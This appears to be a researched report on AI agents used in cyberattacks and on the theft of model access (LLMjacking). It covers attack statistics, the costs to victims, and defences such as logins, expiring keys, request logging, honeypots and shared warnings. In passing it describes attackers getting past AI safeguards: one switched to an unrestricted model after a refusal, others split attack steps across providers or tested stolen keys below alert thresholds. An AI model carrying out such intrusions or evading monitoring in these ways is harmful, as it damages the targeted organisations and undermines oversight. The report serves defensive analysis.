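One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. Faisal reported a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands when a person was in charge. An average and a median aren't directly comparable, but both gaps are much shorter than the 2.4 minutes between scripts at the retailer. Those scripts were long and ran several checks each, so the slower pace doesn't mean the attackers did proportionally less.

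Another campaign lasted 12 days and ran more than 8,000 commands. The captured agent's operators wanted similar persistence, and their step limit was about 12 times that number of commands.

### How common are attacks like these?

The cases that companies publish are probably the most striking ones. Guru and colleagues studied a broader group, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of these users were preparing attacks with Claude. About 69% wanted help developing attack tools, mainly malware, and only 6.5% (54 accounts) used it to move between machines inside a network.

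Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection could explain part of the rise. The score also counts possible damage, so the rise doesn't mean successful attacks increased by the same proportion.

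Anthropic selected the 832 accounts because it had enough information about their activities, so they weren't a random sample. The data don't cover people who used other companies' models or an open server. The study also ended before the summer of 2026, when most of the cases above took place.

Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 used 30 of the attack techniques in a standard catalogue, against a median of 16 for all the accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30, yet GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. They attributed the difference to the software around the model, which let Claude link many steps together. This supports Symantec's argument that a combination of techniques can matter even if none of them is new.

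Cisco Talos collected the logs that programming agents such as Claude Code and Codex had kept on attackers' own computers. These logs record what a user asks the agent. Biasini sorted the activity into three kinds: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for vulnerabilities. In the recorded activity, safeguards gave little protection. One attacker who met a refusal switched to a model without restrictions.

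The attacker's skill made a large difference. Beginners could make working malicious tools, but the tools did little and the beginners struggled to improve them. Experienced attackers got much more sophisticated results. This is some evidence against Symantec's view that an operator can give the model a goal and leave it to work. But the beginners in the logs were trying to build tools, whereas a beginner who obtained the captured agent would get 74 tools that someone else had already defined.

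Talos could study only attackers whose logs it obtained, so careful attackers are probably missing. Biasini also gave no overall count of each kind of use.

Google's reports suggest that attackers are using complete agent systems more. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant and published on 30 October, gives advice on dealing with intrusions by attackers who use ARTEX and similar agent frameworks made for security testing. The group's 16 November report says that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks in which several agents work autonomously.

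Adding up the cases from Google, Unit 42 and Symantec wouldn't give a reliable total. The companies may have investigated some of the same campaigns, and they don't share a definition of an AI-assisted attack. Symantec's retailer case would count under a broad definition but not under one that required an agent to act alone.

### Did any of these attacks use a hijacked model?

No investigator has shown that a hijacked model directed any of the successful break-ins described here. Anthropic banned the accounts that GTG-1002 used and didn't describe them as stolen. OpenAI was running its own models in the Hugging Face case. Sysdig couldn't identify the model in either of its two cases, and Symantec couldn't identify the one the retailer's attackers used. Clark raised LLMjacking in the JadePuffer report only as a possibility, noting that an agent running on stolen credentials would cost its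 operator almost nothing.

Unit 42 filed both the Cairn report and the report on the attacker involved in several kinds of crime under "DeepSeek", the name of a Chinese developer and its models. Anyone can download many of these models or pay to use them, so the name alone doesn't show whose computer or account the attackers used.

The closest case is still the attack on a French online shop that Zenity described, which ran on hijacked AI infrastructure.

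Attackers are stealing access to models on a large scale. National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarising an earlier Google report, says underground prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. It also describes an intruder who used a leaked access token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud account, then looked for more graphics processors. The summary doesn't say why the intruder wanted them.

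SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported on another theft from May 2026. An attacker gained administrator rights in a cloud account, filled in the form required to switch on a model, and sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider slowed the traffic. One agent taking a step every ten seconds would need about 23 days to send that many, so the attacker was more likely reselling access, testing limits or running a very large number of jobs at once.

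The lack of a confirmed case is only limited evidence that none has happened, because the agent's target and the owner of the hijacked model each see only part of the attack. Someone would have to match records from both to confirm a case. A provider could do this if a victim shared the times and text of the commands, and investigators who seized an attacker's computer might find both parts of the attack in its logs.

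## What hijacking costs the owners, and which defences work

On 2 November 2026 Google warned that criminals were running up bills on companies' AI accounts. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes Google's finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and that the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the thieves. These charges appeared on real accounts, whereas Sysdig calculated its 2024 figure of $46,000 a day from list prices.

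### Where Google's figures come from

The figures come from Mandiant, which organisations call in after a break-in. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Mandiant worked on several such cases during 2026, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) says the cases involved more than one cloud company and model provider.

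The figures are a poor guide to a typical loss, because a company that loses $500 to a stolen key is unlikely to call Mandiant. The victims may also have paid less than they were charged, because providers sometimes agree to waive part of a fraudulent bill.

The attacker who ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours cost the victim about $2,000 a minute. This attacker was supplying stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to models. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while Markovic put a comparable legitimate subscription at $100 to $250. Google concluded that the service could profit only by using stolen keys. Jet Night would need about 17,000 subscribers to take in $1 million in a month, so the victim probably lost far more than the thieves earned.

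The thieves most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a program's key or a token that keeps a user logged in. Others searched public code on GitHub, a site where developers share software, for API keys that developers had left there by mistake. A group that Google calls UNC6993 set up a fake sign-up page for a community of LLM users. The page got visitors to paste in data from the real service that contained an active access token. With that token, the thieves needed neither a password nor the extra login code that many services require.

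### What the owner of a self-hosted server loses

The owner of a self-hosted server gets no bill from a model provider. If a thief keeps a 400-watt computer busy all day and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the owner pays less than $2 a day for the power. At ten seconds a step, the captured agent's full allowance of steps would use about $22 of electricity. The owner is more likely to notice slow answers than a higher electricity bill.

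The loss can be much greater if the owner has connected the model to other systems. Pillar Security, whose decoy recorded Operation Bizarre Bazaar, warned that intruders also take data from conversations and use MCP servers to reach a company's files, databases and internal services. An Ollama server with no tools or saved conversations exposes little of this.

Owners of company gateways can suffer both kinds of loss. In August, Microsoft (2026) described attackers breaking into AI gateways and workflow tools, stealing credentials, getting into the databases behind the software and using the machines to make money. On servers running Kestra, a program for automating tasks, they installed XMRig, the mining software that the script sent to Symantec's decoy was also meant to install.

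### Keeping servers off the internet

According to Antipov's summary, Symantec advises closing access that requires no login, limiting what agents are allowed to do, and tracking spending on models. Clark gave more detailed advice for self-hosted models and recommended treating an open model server like an open database. Nobody appears to have measured how many hijacks each defence prevents, so the best way to judge the defences is by how the theft works.

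The simplest defence is to make the server unreachable from the internet. If one person uses a model on one computer, Kaspersky recommends setting the server to accept requests only from that computer. For a shared model, Clark recommends an internal network address and a firewall in front of any remote access. The hijack then fails at the first step, because a scanner gets no reply and can't add the server to its list.

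Even opening a server for an afternoon is risky. Lenhard wrote that the first malicious request reached Vectoral's decoys within five hours, and that within a week 700 to 1,000 addresses were visiting them each day.

An owner may think the server is closed when it isn't, especially with Docker, which can route traffic around a firewall. Clark therefore advised organisations to scan their own addresses from outside their network.

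This defence doesn't help with a stolen API key, because the commercial provider's endpoint has to be on the internet for its customers to use it. It also doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the company's network. The captured agent had tools for reaching internal systems through a vulnerable web server, so an unprotected model behind such a server could still be within reach.

### Requiring a login

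A login keeps attackers from using a server even after a scanner has found it. Ollama doesn't check passwords itself, so the owner has to put another program in front of it that does. Kaspersky recommends requiring logins even on a company's internal network, which would also help against an intruder who has taken over one office computer.

A login doesn't stop a thief who has a valid key, as was usual in Google's cases. It may also fail if a flaw in the software lets an attacker bypass it. Microsoft thought the Kestra attackers had probably got in by exploiting the exposed software. Owners therefore also need to install security updates, including those for the login program.

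### Keys that expire and keys that do less

A long-lived key works until somebody cancels it, so a key that a developer accidentally published two years ago may still be valid. Red Sky Alliance describes a case investigated by the security company Fortinet, in which an attacker used a leaked long-lived credential to access AI models on a victim's Amazon cloud account. If the credential had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time the attacker found it.

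A company can also limit what a key allows. A customer-service bot needs one model and perhaps a few thousand requests a day. A key restricted to that is worth much less to a reseller than one that can switch on any model in the account.

Short-lived keys don't help if the thief can make new ones. The Hacker News reported that some attackers used stolen employee credentials to create new access keys, which let them avoid the extra login code. Others used an account's permission to issue temporary credentials and gave themselves access to more powerful accounts. Companies therefore have to restrict who can create keys, and watch for new ones.

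Replacing a stolen key also fails if the attacker still has access to the system. In one intrusion that Microsoft described, the attacker had altered RAGFlow, a program for building AI applications, to intercept any model provider's key that the owner added later, which would have included replacements for stolen keys.

Even a key that works for only a few hours can cost its owner a lot. At the rate in the Jet Night case, an hour of use costs about $125,000.

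### Spending limits and alerts

A hard spending limit caps the bill, though it doesn't prevent the theft. With an alert, the charges continue until somebody reads it and acts. Billing figures can also arrive hours late. In the Jet Night case, a two-hour delay in getting an alert to the right person would have cost a quarter of a million dollars.

Some companies avoid hard limits because reaching one also cuts off their own programs. With a hard limit in place, a thief can disrupt the business by using up the allowance. In another of Google's cases, a resale operation called newapi.pro drained a victim's quotas to serve its own customers. A separate limit for each key would reduce this problem, since a thief who used up the test system's allowance wouldn't affect the customer-service bot.

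Alerts also tend to miss a thief who is only testing a key. Markovic reported that the group collecting keys from GitHub checked them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A victim would notice only when heavy use began, perhaps after the key had been sold.

The captured agent might never set off an alert on a large account. A full run of 100,000 steps at the GPT-5 price used earlier would cost about $260 a day. That would stand out on a hobbyist's account, but a company that spends thousands of dollars a day on AI could easily miss it. Tracking spending, as Symantec recommends, is therefore better for catching resellers than for catching a single attack agent.

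### Keeping a record of requests

Owners could identify the captured agent much more easily from a log of what the model received. The agent's first request contained its instructions and about 74 tool definitions, many for attacking computers. An office chatbot doesn't need these tools, so even a simple check for unfamiliar tools could flag the request.

Clark recommended watching for unusual numbers of requests and for text that looks like part of an attack tool. VAPT, for example, put the same markers around the results of its test commands. An attacker can easily change such markers, and legitimate security testers use similar text, so a person still has to review the matches.

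Logging doesn't stop a request unless the company connects it to something that blocks traffic. It also creates a privacy risk, because a full log contains whatever employees typed, including personal or secret information, and an intruder may steal it. Many companies keep only the time, the key and the size of each request, which is enough to notice a sudden increase but not to find out what a thief was doing.

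Attackers can also make their traffic look familiar. Those who supplied newapi.pro registered a web address that resembled the address of one of the victim's internal machines, then sent the victim's AI traffic through it. A busy administrator might well have missed that address in a list of connections.

### Limiting agents and MCP servers

Restricting access rights reduces the damage a stranger can do after getting in. A company can let an MCP server read only one folder and block it from changing files or running commands. It can also require a person to approve any action that moves money or deletes data.

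Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in interim guidance in the summer of 2026. According to Cunningham (2026), who works for the security company Darktrace, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, limiting its permissions and access to data, monitoring its activity, and matching the controls to how much it can do without a person. The guidance covers agents that organisations use, so it is more relevant to an open MCP server than to a model somebody left running at home.

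Restricting the owner's agents wouldn't have hindered the captured agent's planning, because the attackers brought their own tools.

None of these measures protects the servers that the agent attacks, because the servers' owners don't control the hijacked model. Those owners depend on ordinary security work, such as installing updates and replacing leaked passwords. Symantec said the agent's techniques weren't new, so this work should help against many of them.

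### The owners who aren't watching

Advice to monitor a model server assumes that its owner knows the server is open and reads the logs. Clark pointed out that if an outsider has discovered an exposed server, its owner is almost by definition not watching it. A company that follows security news and checks its logs has probably closed its servers already. The advice is least likely to reach a developer who has forgotten about a test machine.

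Even an owner who looked might misunderstand the signs. Clark wrote that the owner in the VAPT case would have seen a busy machine and an open connection, but nothing that revealed a multi-stage attack.

A large company can partly solve this by having its security team search for model servers that other employees have set up. The team doesn't need help from whoever forgot the server. But the team will miss rented machines that an employee paid for personally, and home users have no security team.

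### Software makers and scanners

A safer default protects people who never read security advice. When an owner opens Ollama to other machines, Ollama could still refuse outside requests until the owner sets a password or turns the protection off. Redis, a widely used database, introduced a similar protection in 2016.

Ollama doesn't seem to have made such a change in 2026. Clark wrote in June that it had no built-in login, and in November Cornelißen was still warning that its Docker example made servers reachable from outside. Ollama reasonably argues that owners need different kinds of login, but owners could still add something better than a simple password. A stronger objection is that programs that now connect without a password could stop working. A new default also wouldn't help servers whose owners never install the update.

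Companies that scan the internet can find the forgotten servers, so they could tell the owners. Closing the roughly 23,000 hosts that the scanners kept finding, out of 175,000 in SentinelOne's count, would remove most of the dependable supply, so nobody would have to contact every owner.

Reaching the owners is harder than finding the servers. A scanner gets an internet address, which usually identifies only an internet provider or a cloud company. That company has to look up the customer and pass on the warning, which some customers will mistake for a scam. Cloud companies can help most because they know who rents each machine and how to contact them. Scanning companies publish or sell their results, so an attacker may see a server listed before its owner gets the warning.

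### What model providers can do

A commercial provider sees every request to its models and knows how each account normally behaves, so it could pause an account that usually sends a few thousand requests a day and suddenly sends half a million. It could also search requests for instructions that researchers have found in a decoy.

Banning a stolen account stops the thief but also cuts off the victim. It's usually better to cancel the stolen key and leave the rest of the account working. There is some evidence that cancelling keys hurts resellers. Jet Night announced several outages on Telegram, which Google thought were probably caused by victims discovering the thefts and cancelling their keys. But the service could return when it got more keys. Lenhard had written in June that resellers also rely on accounts registered in bulk to replace those they lose.

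Attackers can also divide the steps of an attack among several models and systems, so each provider may see a few harmless-looking requests and miss the pattern. In their May 2026 report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that attackers were already doing this.

Bans don't work on open-weight models running on private machines. Anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has a complete copy that can run without contacting the developer. The developer has no account to ban, can't see the requests and can't take the copy back. Mittelsteadt and colleagues were especially worried by the prospect of sophisticated attacks from models run this way, because neither a model provider nor a cloud company could intervene.

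A hijacked private machine is a little easier to deal with than one that belongs to the attacker, because its owner would presumably want to stop the hijacking and an internet provider can contact them. But somebody has to notice the hijacking first, and the attacker can move to another open server.

### Proposals for decoys and shared warnings

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that detecting attack agents should become a priority because so little is known about how they behave. Three of their report's 12 recommendations are about honeypots for agents.

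Under the proposal, governments and philanthropists would pay for public research on how to design decoys for AI agents and recognise the agents that visit them. They would also create incentives for companies to develop decoys as products. Organisations that already run honeypots would start collecting data on agents. Companies such as Symantec and Sekoia are already doing part of this work.

Relying on security companies is quick, but they choose what to publish and may prefer striking cases. Public funding could pay for running decoys for years and publishing the routine results, including how rarely agents appear. These results would help show how common such agents are, which Symantec's single capture can't.

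Mittelsteadt and colleagues proposed an international body, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange (ACE), to share what the decoys and other systems find. It would collect warning signs from model providers, cloud companies and others who run the systems that agents use, and help them act together. They modelled it on the Global Signal Exchange, which shares information about online scams. They also called for a standard alert format so that companies could easily use each other's warnings.

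The exchange could let a model provider and a victim's cloud company match their records of the same attack. Companies may hesitate to take part because the records contain customers' private data and because detailed attack instructions could leak. They could start by sharing less sensitive information, such as the addresses that sent the requests and distinctive phrases from the instructions.

The exchange would still have little information about a model running on a forgotten home server, because no provider receives the requests and the owner isn't monitoring them. Decoys that imitate such servers could supply some of this information if their operators agreed to share what they recorded.
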